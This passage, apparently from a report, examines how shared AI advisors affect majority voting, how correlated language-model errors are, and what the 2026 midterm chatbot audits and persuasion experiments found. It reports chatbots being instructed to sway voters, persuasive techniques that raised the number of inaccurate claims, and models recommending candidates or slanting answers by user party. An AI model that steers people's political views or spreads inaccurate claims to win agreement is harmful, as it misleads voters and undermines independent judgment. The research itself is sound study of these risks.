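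If people follow a shared advisor often enough for it to decide every vote, it changes nothing when it and the unaided majority would both be right or both be wrong. It helps when it is right and the majority would have been wrong, and harms when it is wrong and the majority would have been right. The share of cases where it helps minus the share where it harms equals the advisor's accuracy minus the unaided majority's. So the advisor helps the group exactly when it is more accurate than the unaided majority. People want to follow it because it is more accurate than a single voter, but that comparison is irrelevant to whether it helps the group.

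At lower reliance rates, the advisor may determine the group's decision in some kinds of case but not others, so it also matters which cases it gets wrong. The table gives the accuracy of majority voting in a very large group across 100 cases, 75 ordinary and 25 misleading, with an advisor that is wrong in 20 of the 100. Without the advisor, the accuracy would be 0.75.

| Voters' competence (ordinary, misleading) | Reliance rate | Advisor errs only in misleading cases | Advisor errs equally often in both | Advisor errs only in ordinary cases |
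|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80, 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.55, 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

In the second row, voters do well enough in ordinary cases to overrule a mistaken advisor, and the wrong majority in misleading cases is small enough for a correct advisor to reverse. The advisor can therefore only help, and it helps most if it is right in the cases where people go wrong. In the third row, the wrong majority in misleading cases is too large for the advisor to reverse, but the correct majority in ordinary cases is narrow enough for a mistaken advisor to reverse. The advisor therefore does harm unless all its errors fall in cases that people would get wrong anyway.

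An AI system that learned from the same newspapers and textbooks as the voters could easily be misled in the same cases. Its score on a test made up mostly of ordinary questions would then overstate how well it could correct the public's mistakes.

### Knowing when to follow

So far, voters have followed the advisor as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calls this blind deference. His example is someone who agrees with seven in ten New York Times editorials and believes she knows when to reject them, but does no better than if she had chosen at random which seven to agree with. Another reader might notice the newspaper's blind spots or the commercial pressures on it, and so disagree mostly when it is wrong.

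Estlund argues that this second kind of deference can make voters more competent without making their votes dependent. He gives examples in which a leader is right 80 percent of the time and two voters are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of each other. These examples don't extend to large groups. In one of them, each voter is right 62.5 percent of the time when the leader is right and 50 percent when the leader is wrong. Estlund says the two votes are also independent within each of these cases, but his figures imply that when the leader is wrong, both voters are right 23.75 percent of the time, instead of the 25 percent that independence would give. The votes are independent overall only because this slight tendency to disagree cancels the leader's influence. If every pair of voters had the same tendency, the group could have at most 20 members, since many votes cannot all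 disagree with one another. Estlund left open whether real voters could behave like this.

In a large group, then, votes will be correlated if people do better when the advisor is right than when it is wrong. Selective deference is still valuable, because rarely following the advisor's mistakes protects the majority vote in a large group. If the advisor is right 80 percent of the time, and voters adopt its correct answers 60 percent of the time and its wrong ones 10 percent of the time, they follow it in half of all cases on average, as in the first example.

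| | Blind reliance | Selective reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a correct answer | 50% | 60% |
| Follows a wrong answer | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy of each voter | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy of a majority of 101 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

For a very large group, the last figure approaches 1 because 10 percent is below the threshold of one sixth. This assumes that voters recognize the advisor's errors independently. If the same fluent explanation convinces nearly everyone, people will follow the advisor even when it is wrong.

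### Several advisors and their market shares

If voters use different AI advisors, a mistake by one advisor reaches only its own users. Suppose there are three advisors, each is right with probability 0.8, they err independently, and their users always follow them. The group's vote is then a vote among the three advisors, weighted by how many users each has.

Suppose each voter on a yes-or-no question follows one of three advisors, and each advisor is independently right with probability 0.8. If the advisors have 45, 30 and 25 percent of the voters, any two outvote the third. The majority is then right when at least two advisors are, which has probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896. If the shares are 60, 25 and 15 percent, the largest advisor always decides the vote, so the majority is right with probability 0.80.

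The exact shares affect the group's accuracy here only if one advisor has more than half the users. Shares of 49, 49 and 2 percent also give 0.896, because the smallest advisor breaks the tie whenever the other two disagree. If one of the large advisors gains two percentage points from the other, it has 51 percent of the users and accuracy drops to 0.80.

This cutoff is less sharp when users sometimes judge for themselves. If they follow their advisor 40 percent of the time and are otherwise right with probability 0.6, the majority of a very large group is right with probability 0.93, whether the advisors' shares are 45/30/25 or 60/25/15. Because the users' own judgments favor the correct answer, the majority can be right even when the largest advisor is wrong, as long as both smaller ones are right.

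More advisors do not help if they are much worse than the best one. If three advisors are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time and none has more than half the users, the majority is right 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if everyone had used the best. More advisors also do not help if they all make the same mistakes. Karge and colleagues treat a single leader as the worst case because several perfectly correlated leaders sway the whole group in the same direction, just as one leader would. Three brands built on one underlying model could be an example. If the advisors in the first market acted as a single advisor in half of all cases and independently in the rest, accuracy would be 84.8 percent.

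### Panels that look divided

One person can also consult several advisors and follow their majority, but even a very accurate panel often splits. Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisors take each side. They compare how likely a panel is to be divided with how likely its majority is to be right.

As a panel of AI advisors grows, the probability that its majority is correct and the probability that it is visibly divided both approach 1. Which does so faster depends on p, the probability that each advisor is right. Each added advisor multiplies the chance of complete agreement on the correct answer by p and, in large panels, multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)). These factors are equal at p = 0.8. A correct majority is always more likely than a visible division when p is above 0.8, but division eventually becomes more likely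 when p is lower, starting at six advisors for p = 0.6 and at 14 for p = 0.7. A panel of 14 at p = 0.7 is divided about 95 percent of the time, and its majority is right about 94 percent of the time.

If advisors are independent and equally accurate, the probability that the majority is right depends only on the number of votes it leads by. If each advisor is right with probability 0.7, an eight-to-six majority is right with probability 0.845, the same as two advisors who agree. Users are therefore right to trust a narrow majority less than a wide one.

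Unanimity can be a more dangerous sign than a split. Fourteen independent advisors who are each right 70 percent of the time would all be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated correlated advisors, this happened about once in 2,000 questions at a moderate correlation and once in 66 at a stronger one. The correlated panels also split less often, 82.5 percent of the time at the moderate correlation and 63 percent at the stronger one, compared with 95 percent for independent panels. A panel that agrees unusually often may therefore be repeating shared errors, but it may also be answering easy questions. Correlation doesn't always reduce splits, since Sasahara and colleagues also construct a small panel in which positive correlation makes them more common.

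One paper proposes that designers decide separately how to combine a panel's answers and how to display them. A system could show the majority's answer with the margin and an estimate of confidence, explain that some disagreement is normal, and keep a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. The paper contains no tests on real panels or real users, so it is unknown whether people lose trust in divided panels or whether such explanations restore it.

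### Remedies

In this model, a group would decide better if it counted the advisor's answer once instead of once for every member who follows it. The rule for weighted votes gives an advisor that is right with probability 0.8 the weight of about 3.4 independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6. If half of 101 voters follow the advisor, its answer gets the weight of about fifty votes. If the group instead counted its members' own judgments and added the advisor's answer with its proper weight, the advisor would decide the outcome only when the lead was three votes or fewer. The group's accuracy would rise from 0.979 without the advisor to about 0.984, instead of falling to 0.80.

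This requires people to write down their own answer before they consult the advisor. Committees and citizens' assemblies could do this easily, but an election would need a second ballot. The first answers also make the reliance rate measurable, since in the model it equals the share of people who switch among those who initially disagreed with the advisor. The share of all people who end up agreeing with the advisor would overstate reliance. With p = 0.6, a = 0.8 and c = 0.5, 78 percent agree in the end, but 56 percent would have agreed without consulting it.

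Counting the answers people give before consulting the advisor preserves the public's knowledge but also its errors. In the public that shares misleading evidence, the majority of these first answers would be right with probability 0.75, compared with 0.80 for following the advisor. If the errors of the first majority and the advisor are unrelated, comparing their answers shows where to seek new evidence before deciding. They agree in 65 percent of cases and are then right 92 percent of the time, but when they disagree, the advisor is right only 57 percent of the time. If the advisor fails only where people do, the two agree in 95 percent of cases but are right in only 79 percent of those, and a check triggered by disagreement would miss nearly every error.

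If nobody can collect members' answers before they consult the advisor, a group can still limit how many members consult it. Suppose one member in ten always follows the advisor and the rest judge alone. In a large group whose members are each right with probability p = 0.6, this keeps reliance below the threshold at which the advisor's errors become the majority's. The same limit would be a mistake at p = 0.45, where the majority is usually wrong without help. There, more than one member in eleven must follow the advisor for its correct answers to win the vote, and one in ten is barely above that.

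## Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

Having voters consult different AI advisors protects a group only if the advisors make different mistakes. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), Cornell professor David Rand similarly advises individual voters to ask a few models the same question, compare their answers, and, if one differs, ask it why. This catches a mistake only when at least one model avoids it.

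### How to measure shared mistakes

How often two AI systems give the same answer depends heavily on how accurate they are, so their agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions, with unrelated errors. They agree on 82 percent of questions, because both are right on 81 percent and both are wrong on 1 percent. Two systems that are each right on 60 percent, also with unrelated errors, agree on only 52 percent. If that weaker pair agreed on 82 percent, they would both be wrong on 31 percent of questions, almost twice the 16 percent expected if their errors were unrelated.

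A better measure is the correlation r, used earlier for pairs of equally competent voters. For two systems with error rates e₁ and e₂, it is

r = (P(both wrong) − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If two systems are each wrong on 10 percent of questions and both wrong on 5 percent, the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44. They agree on 90 percent of questions, not much above the 82 percent expected if their errors were independent, but they are wrong together five times as often.

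When a question has several wrong answers, it also matters whether the systems choose the same one, because wrong votes spread over many options rarely win a plurality. Researchers can measure this for two systems by counting how often their answers match on the questions both got wrong. This measure is useless for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match.

### What the tests found

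Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards that rank models by test score. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. On that leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

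More accurate models matched more often. On the four-option leaderboard, the researchers' estimates imply a match rate of about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Accuracy made less difference on the other leaderboard.

Models may choose the same wrong answers partly because of the questions. Exam writers include tempting wrong answers, and people who don't know the material would also cluster on those. If the answer key contains a mistake, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger share of strong models' recorded errors than of weak models'. The leaderboards therefore show that models' wrong answers usually cluster, but not how much of this is specific to AI.

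Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another, a common way to evaluate AI systems. A grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models gains from voting. The nine models, released in 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In two tests, they read pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. In a third, they chose between two hypotheses. Each test had 1,000 items, and 100 people had judged each item.

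| Test | Best single model | Majority of the nine | Predicted majority if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% | about 94% | 2.2 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% | about 92% | 2.4 |
| Two hypotheses | 91.2% | 88.7% | about 96% | 2.5 |

The average error correlation on the first test was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, nine models with that correlation are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6. Methods that give the better models more weight recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

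On the first test, the panel's majority was right 4.5 points more often than its average member, which was right 67.5 percent of the time. The best model was Qwen on the first test and Claude on the second, so no single model was the best choice for both. All nine models agreed on 319 items of the first test and were right on 91 percent of them, while the majority was right on about 63 percent of the rest. But equally accurate independent judges would have been right on 99.99 percent of their unanimous answers.

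"Right" here means matching the majority of the 100 people. When people disagree about what a sentence implies, nine models that share a defensible minority reading all count as wrong. Kohli's prediction adjusts for how divided people were on each item, but this explained only about 7 percent of the gap in the first test. The adjustment treats all equally disputed items alike, so it can't rule out that the models share a stricter sense of some words. The models did tend to call sentences contradictory when people did not, and this accounted for half of the cases in which all nine were wrong.

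A correlation of 0.39 between systems' errors would make Rand's advice less useful but not pointless. If two systems were each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and their errors were unrelated, the second would disagree with 90 percent of the first one's mistakes, and answers they agreed on would be right 99 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, the second would disagree with 55 percent of the first one's mistakes, and answers they agreed on would be right 95 percent of the time.

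### Forecasts and committees

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a much higher figure. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The events had already happened, so the models may have read about some of them in training, but leaving out the 154 questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the result.

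The way Spiro defines an error inflates this correlation. Both models' errors are measured from the same outcome, so if both forecast about 50 percent for an event that happened, both are too low by about 50 percentage points. If two people who know nothing each wrote down a random number between 30 and 70 percent for every question, and the answer was yes half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95, although they share no information and no bias. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research, but a fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is firmer evidence of a shared fault.

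Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. Twenty of these were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from ten families. The models voted to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Each item was known to be good or bad, so the researchers could test whether models err together more on one kind than on the other.

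In their model of voting, each AI system has a hidden score for each case and approves if the score passes a cutoff. Scores from open-weight models of different families had an average correlation of 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. These figures look higher than Kohli's because they compare scores, not votes. For two models that are each right 80 percent of the time, a score correlation of 0.6 means an error correlation of about 0.37, close to Kohli's 0.39. A very large committee of such models would be right only about 86 percent of the time. Repeated scores from the same model had a median correlation of 1, so polling it three times added almost nothing.

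The averages for good and bad cases are nearly equal, but the two figures differed for some pairs of models, and such a difference can change how strong the evidence from a vote is. Suppose five models each approve a sound program with probability 0.8 and a faulty one with probability 0.25. If their errors are unrelated, unanimous approval is over 300 times as likely for a sound program as for a faulty one. If they always vote alike on faulty programs because they overlook the same faults, but their errors on sound programs are still unrelated, unanimous approval is only 1.3 times as likely for a sound program. In that extreme case, a four-to-one vote for approval is better evidence than a unanimous one, because the models never split on a faulty program.

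A committee can allow for this by changing how many approvals it requires. Li and Hai set that number using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Setting it according to which kind of mistake was worse reduced the committee's losses by 13 percent compared with majority rule. Also accounting for correlations between the models' errors brought the reduction to 16 percent.

### Why systems err alike

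Spiro suggests three causes without testing them. Developers train their models on much the same public text, so the models learn the same stories and have the same gaps. They then adjust the models with ratings from people, who may reward similar habits in every model. Nearly all the models also use the same basic design, the transformer.

Kim and colleagues could examine which similarities matter because they knew who built each model and, for the larger leaderboard, how. On that leaderboard, models from the same company matched on 7 percentage points more of their shared errors, and models with the same architecture on 8 points more. Both effects are small compared with the similarity between models that share neither. Typical pairs of such models matched on about 40 percent of their shared errors, while random picks would match on 13 percent. Most of the similarity therefore extends across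 companies and designs, which fits shared training text better than shared engineering, though questions with tempting wrong answers would also produce it. Li and Hai likewise found no clear extra correlation within model families on bad cases after accounting for the task and the models' capability.

Developers also train some models on text that other models wrote, a practice called *distillation*, which could pass on the original model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues report one pair of models that seems to involve some kind of copying. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time, and the researchers knew of no published link between the two. Distillation or a common base model could explain this, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

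The pages that chatbots find when they search the web are another common cause of their answers. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes an unfounded accusation against a Texas Senate candidate that showed signs of a Russian disinformation campaign. When the monitoring group NewsGuard asked about it, Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, AFP found that the tools cited the fact-checkers. A correction on the web can therefore reach several systems at once, just as a falsehood can. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to pick up, so some common causes may be deliberate.

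### How chatbots differed in the 2026 midterms

The error correlations above come mostly from older models and from tests with fixed questions. Studies of the chatbots available to Americans before the November 2026 elections covered newer systems, but they mainly counted errors without measuring how much the errors overlapped.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR reports that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting rules and deadlines, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had done some of the testing through a programming interface instead of the public website, so some safeguards may have been missing. The researchers replied that they had tested Claude both ways and found similar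 results.

Chatbots with different error rates may still make related errors. If Claude got every question wrong that ChatGPT did, a voter who asked both would discover ChatGPT's mistakes only when the two gave different wrong answers. But the different error rates do mean that many of the errors were avoidable, since another chatbot got those questions right. For dates and rules, an official website is a better source than either chatbot.

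*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) found that all six models tested were less accurate in Spanish than in English, but by different amounts. The drop was more than 20 percent for Meta's Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini, and 7 percent for GPT-5.5. Spanish speakers can reduce this loss of accuracy by switching chatbots, but they can't eliminate it. All six models rarely endorsed false claims in English, with none endorsing more than 4 percent of the misleading claims they were given.

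Estimates of overall accuracy vary widely. The start-up Forum AI, in a study described by AFP, found a factual error in almost 40 percent of election answers from eight models, whereas Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent. The two studies probably asked different questions and counted errors differently. Neither number is a suitable value for the accuracy of "AI" on political questions in the shared-advisor formula.

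Chatbots also differ in how willing they are to recommend a candidate. A Yale University study described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *36 % من المشاركين استعانوا بالذكاء الاصطناعي لاختيار مرشحي مجلس الشيوخ* had about 2,500 regular chatbot users in 35 states talk to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok about their Senate race. When users asked for a choice without giving their own views, only Grok recommended someone with any regularity, in 14 percent of conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent, with Gemini and Grok in between. The study did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate, and a difference in willingness does not mean that two chatbots would recommend different candidates to the same voter. It does affect how many voters receive a recommendation they could rely on.

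### Personalized answers

One chatbot can also give different people different answers. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested this in people's own ChatGPT accounts, with 160 users just before the election and 167 about a week after it. In each account, ChatGPT answered every question twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely words an answer the same way twice, so the repeats showed how much of any difference was ordinary variation. Two AI models rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale.

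CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that, before the election, ChatGPT's memory moved answers toward the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation. An answer with memory was at least one point closer to the user's party than the one without it 19 percent of the time, and at least one point further away 14 percent of the time. The shift after the vote was similar but statistically less certain, and the post calls all these results preliminary.

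ChatGPT does personalize its answers, but only slightly, so Democrats and Republicans who ask it the same question get nearly the same answer. The differences also seem to be in emphasis, and two voters who are given the same false claim with different slants are both misinformed.

The judges were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, which may share a bias even though they come from different companies. A constant shared bias should have little effect on the measured effect of memory, because the judges did not know which answers used memory, and the bias would largely cancel out when the researchers compared answers with and without it. It would, however, distort the judges' ratings of how partisan ChatGPT's answers were overall.

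The larger change in the Princeton data affected all users at once. When asked before the vote whom to support given some priority, ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. When asked afterward whom the user should have supported, it named one in 34 of 616 answers, mostly Democrats, and equally often with memory on and off. Over the same period, the share of voting-advice answers that cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit source of official voting information, fell from 78 percent to none. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense of the question made the difference. Either way, one company's settings can, within days, change the advice that all its users receive, which could not happen if the same people had asked a few hundred neighbors.

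### Groups of people and models

If models make similar mistakes, a group of them may gain more from adding people than from adding another model. Abels and Lenaerts tested this with news headlines in *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025). Some headlines were genuine, and in others the experimenters had swapped the groups being compared, for instance by reversing a claim that men are more likely than women to feel better off. Models from seven developers and human participants judged how likely each headline was to be real.

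Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but people gained more from voting. Majority voting raised accuracy from an average of 55 percent to 61.1 percent for people, and from 61 percent to 65.2 percent for models. The models' answers were more alike, averaging 0.86 on a similarity scale where 0 means unrelated answers and 1 means the closest possible match, compared with 0.39 for people. Combining models could also make a bias more visible. Only a minority of the models showed a significant gender bias on their own, but their average did, presumably because averaging removed their individual differences and left what they had in common.

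Small mixed groups performed between the two kinds of unmixed group, and larger mixed groups outperformed both. When the researchers chose the models by their scores on a standard test, mixed groups also outperformed groups made up only of strong models. Giving each member more weight on the kinds of headline it judged well improved the results further and, in mixed groups, made the biases insignificant.

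A simplified example with invented numbers shows how adding less accurate judges can improve a group's decisions. Suppose three models always vote alike and are right 65 percent of the time. Twenty people, each independently right 55 percent of the time, reach the right answer by majority 67 percent of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The majority of all 23 votes is right 71 percent of the time. The three models decide close votes, and when they are wrong, a clear enough majority of the people can overrule them.

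Real people's errors are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, especially if the people consulted one of the models before answering. The gain also depends on the models being only moderately better than people. If a model is right 95 percent of the time and each person 55 percent, the weighted voting rule gives the model about as much weight as 15 people, and a small group would almost never have reason to overrule it. The headlines were difficult for everyone, so people were more useful partners than they usually would be.

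## Whether using AI makes people's opinions and errors more alike

Different chatbots often give the same wrong answer, but this affects a vote only if people adopt it. Four claims about AI's effect on the public are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence:

- AI shifts people's opinions.
- AI shifts different people in the same direction.
- AI narrows the spread of people's answers.
- AI makes people wrong on the same questions.

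Only the claim that AI leads people to make the same mistakes directly contradicts the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes. Suppose five people estimate how many jobs a data center will create and guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If a chatbot persuades each of them to add 10, their guesses stay as far apart as before. If it instead persuades them to move halfway toward 30, the guesses narrow to between 20 and 40. That move makes four of the five people more accurate if the true number is 30. If the true number is 50, the one person who was right is now wrong, and the group's average is still off by 20.

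### How many people ask AI about politics

Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8 percent, in a Pew Research survey, to 40 percent, in one by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Princeton CITP, which cites both, attributes the gap to how the surveys worded the question. Both figures may leave out people who read the AI summaries in search results, which 65 percent of Americans say they see at least sometimes.

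Far fewer people ask a chatbot how to vote. Besides the British figure of nearly 5 percent, Erikson reports that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before the parliamentary election of October 2025. The Dutch data protection authority tested popular chatbots before that election and found that they recommended two of the fifteen parties far too often. Voters with different views could therefore have received the same advice. The authority didn't study voters, so its results don't show how many people followed the advice.

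### AI can shift opinions

The best established of the four claims is that AI can shift opinions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, and others saw suggested phrases from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who saw suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the opinions of those who wrote unaided.

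About 30 percent of the people with the biased assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect. The researchers didn't design the experiment to explain the difference. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterward.

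In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task to see how far each person moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people who had AI help again shifted toward the assistant's position, while the control group's did not. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterward reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers last measured opinions shortly after the task, so it is unknown whether the shift lasts.

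These assistants were biased on purpose. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ordinary chatbot has a similar effect. In the study, 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read a factually accurate one by GPT-4o. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries 3.57.

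That difference is 0.14 standard deviations, about half the effect of summaries that the researchers told GPT-4o to write from a liberal perspective (0.28). The effect is small and comes from one model and two events. But it shows that accurate text can influence opinions through what it emphasizes, so checking a chatbot's facts would not detect this.

Chatbots designed to persuade have larger effects. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of this effect remained a month later. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that about one in 25 US participants changed their stated voting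 intention (AFP, in the Nigerian newspaper *Vanguard*). In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, about one in ten did.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's agreement with a political statement by about 12 points out of 100. A month after an earlier conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained and instructed a model after its initial training mattered more than its size.

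The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, and each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This held across countries and models, so a voter who switched chatbots might not avoid the inaccurate claims.

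Both teams paid people to talk to a chatbot about politics. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign could differ. They could be smaller, since a voter can close the chat and will hear from the other side, or larger, since a voter who asks for neutral information doesn't expect an argument.

### Whether people shift in the same direction

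If chatbots tailored their arguments to each person, they could push different people in different directions, but so far tailoring seems to add little to their persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the person they were talking to, including their initial opinion and their reasons for it, which added only 0.43 points to the effect on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The same arguments therefore seem to work on many different people, and a widely used chatbot that favored one side could move most of its users toward that side.

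The results from Shu and colleagues partly support this. The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by about the same amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points, while the conservative summaries had a statistically clear effect only on conservatives. The default summaries shifted readers overall, but the shift was not detectable within any of the three groups. Although small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within them. The evidence that an ordinary chatbot moves everyone the same way is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a deliberately biased one does.

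Persuasion can also bring opposing camps closer together. In the American experiment, the chatbots had more effect on people who initially opposed their candidate than on those who already supported her or him. If one chatbot argued for Harris to everyone, Trump supporters would move toward her more than her own supporters would, and the gap between the two groups would shrink.

ChatGPT's memory of past conversations has the opposite effect. In the Princeton audit, memory moved the answers it gave Democrats and Republicans 0.19 standard deviations further apart. The effect was largest for Democrats when they asked for voting advice and for Republicans when they asked about local election news. The audit did not measure users' opinions, and a difference this small would hardly offset a bias shared by all the answers.

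Small shifts in one direction can still change a result. In an electorate where 51 percent would vote for the correct option, the correct side loses if one in 25 of its supporters switches, because its share falls to 49 percent. If the same number of people changed their minds but half switched in each direction, the result would stay the same.

### Whether answers become more alike

Most of the evidence that AI narrows the range of what people produce comes from creative work. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had nearly 300 people write very short stories, and let some of them ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better, and less creative writers gained the most, but the stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. A 2025 meta-analysis by Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel, covering 28 studies, found that people who worked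 with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation better on creative tasks than people who worked alone, but the diversity of their ideas was nearly 0.9 standard deviations lower.

Stories have no correct answer, so they can become more alike without anyone making a mistake. In politics, this evidence mostly applies to the stage before a vote, when people propose options and a chatbot they all use may leave out good ones.

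Schoenegger, Park, Karger and Tetlock had 991 people forecast the answers to six questions, and gave most of them an AI assistant that either followed good forecasting practice or was deliberately overconfident. Both versions improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with a control group that used a weaker chatbot. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the study does not establish why even the overconfident assistant helped.

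Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether AI help made forecasts less diverse and so made the crowd's combined forecast less accurate. They found no consistent evidence that it did. This is one of the few direct tests of that effect, but it used only six questions, which is too few to settle the matter. If AI misled most people on one question in ten, a set of six would contain no such question more than half the time.

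### Whether people make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes arise when people all receive the same advice and their accuracy depends on whether it is right. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes an experiment in which 370 university students judged résumés. They were right 68.2 percent of the time without advice, 72.7 percent with correct advice, and 57.6 percent with incorrect advice. These figures combine students who were told the advice came from an AI with students who were told it came from a person.

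Students with advice were no more accurate overall than those without it, but their accuracy depended on the advisor. Both changes in accuracy imply that students adopted the advice about 15 percent of the time when it contradicted their own judgment. If people are right 68 percent of the time on their own, that rate would have to reach about 27 percent before most of them repeated the advisor's errors. At 15 percent, a majority of 101 students with incorrect advice would still be right about 94 percent of the time if every résumé were equally difficult. But résumés differ in difficulty, and on those that most students find hard, even a little reliance on incorrect advice could make the majority wrong.

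*Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyzes ten sets of decisions that people made with and without AI help, and compares two ways of using the AI. In the first, a person makes a choice, sees the AI's answer and may change her mind. In the second, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has also judged independently breaks the tie. This amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people who had no AI, and includes the résumé experiment.

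| | When the AI or advisor was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students judging résumés with advice | +4.6 | −10.6 |
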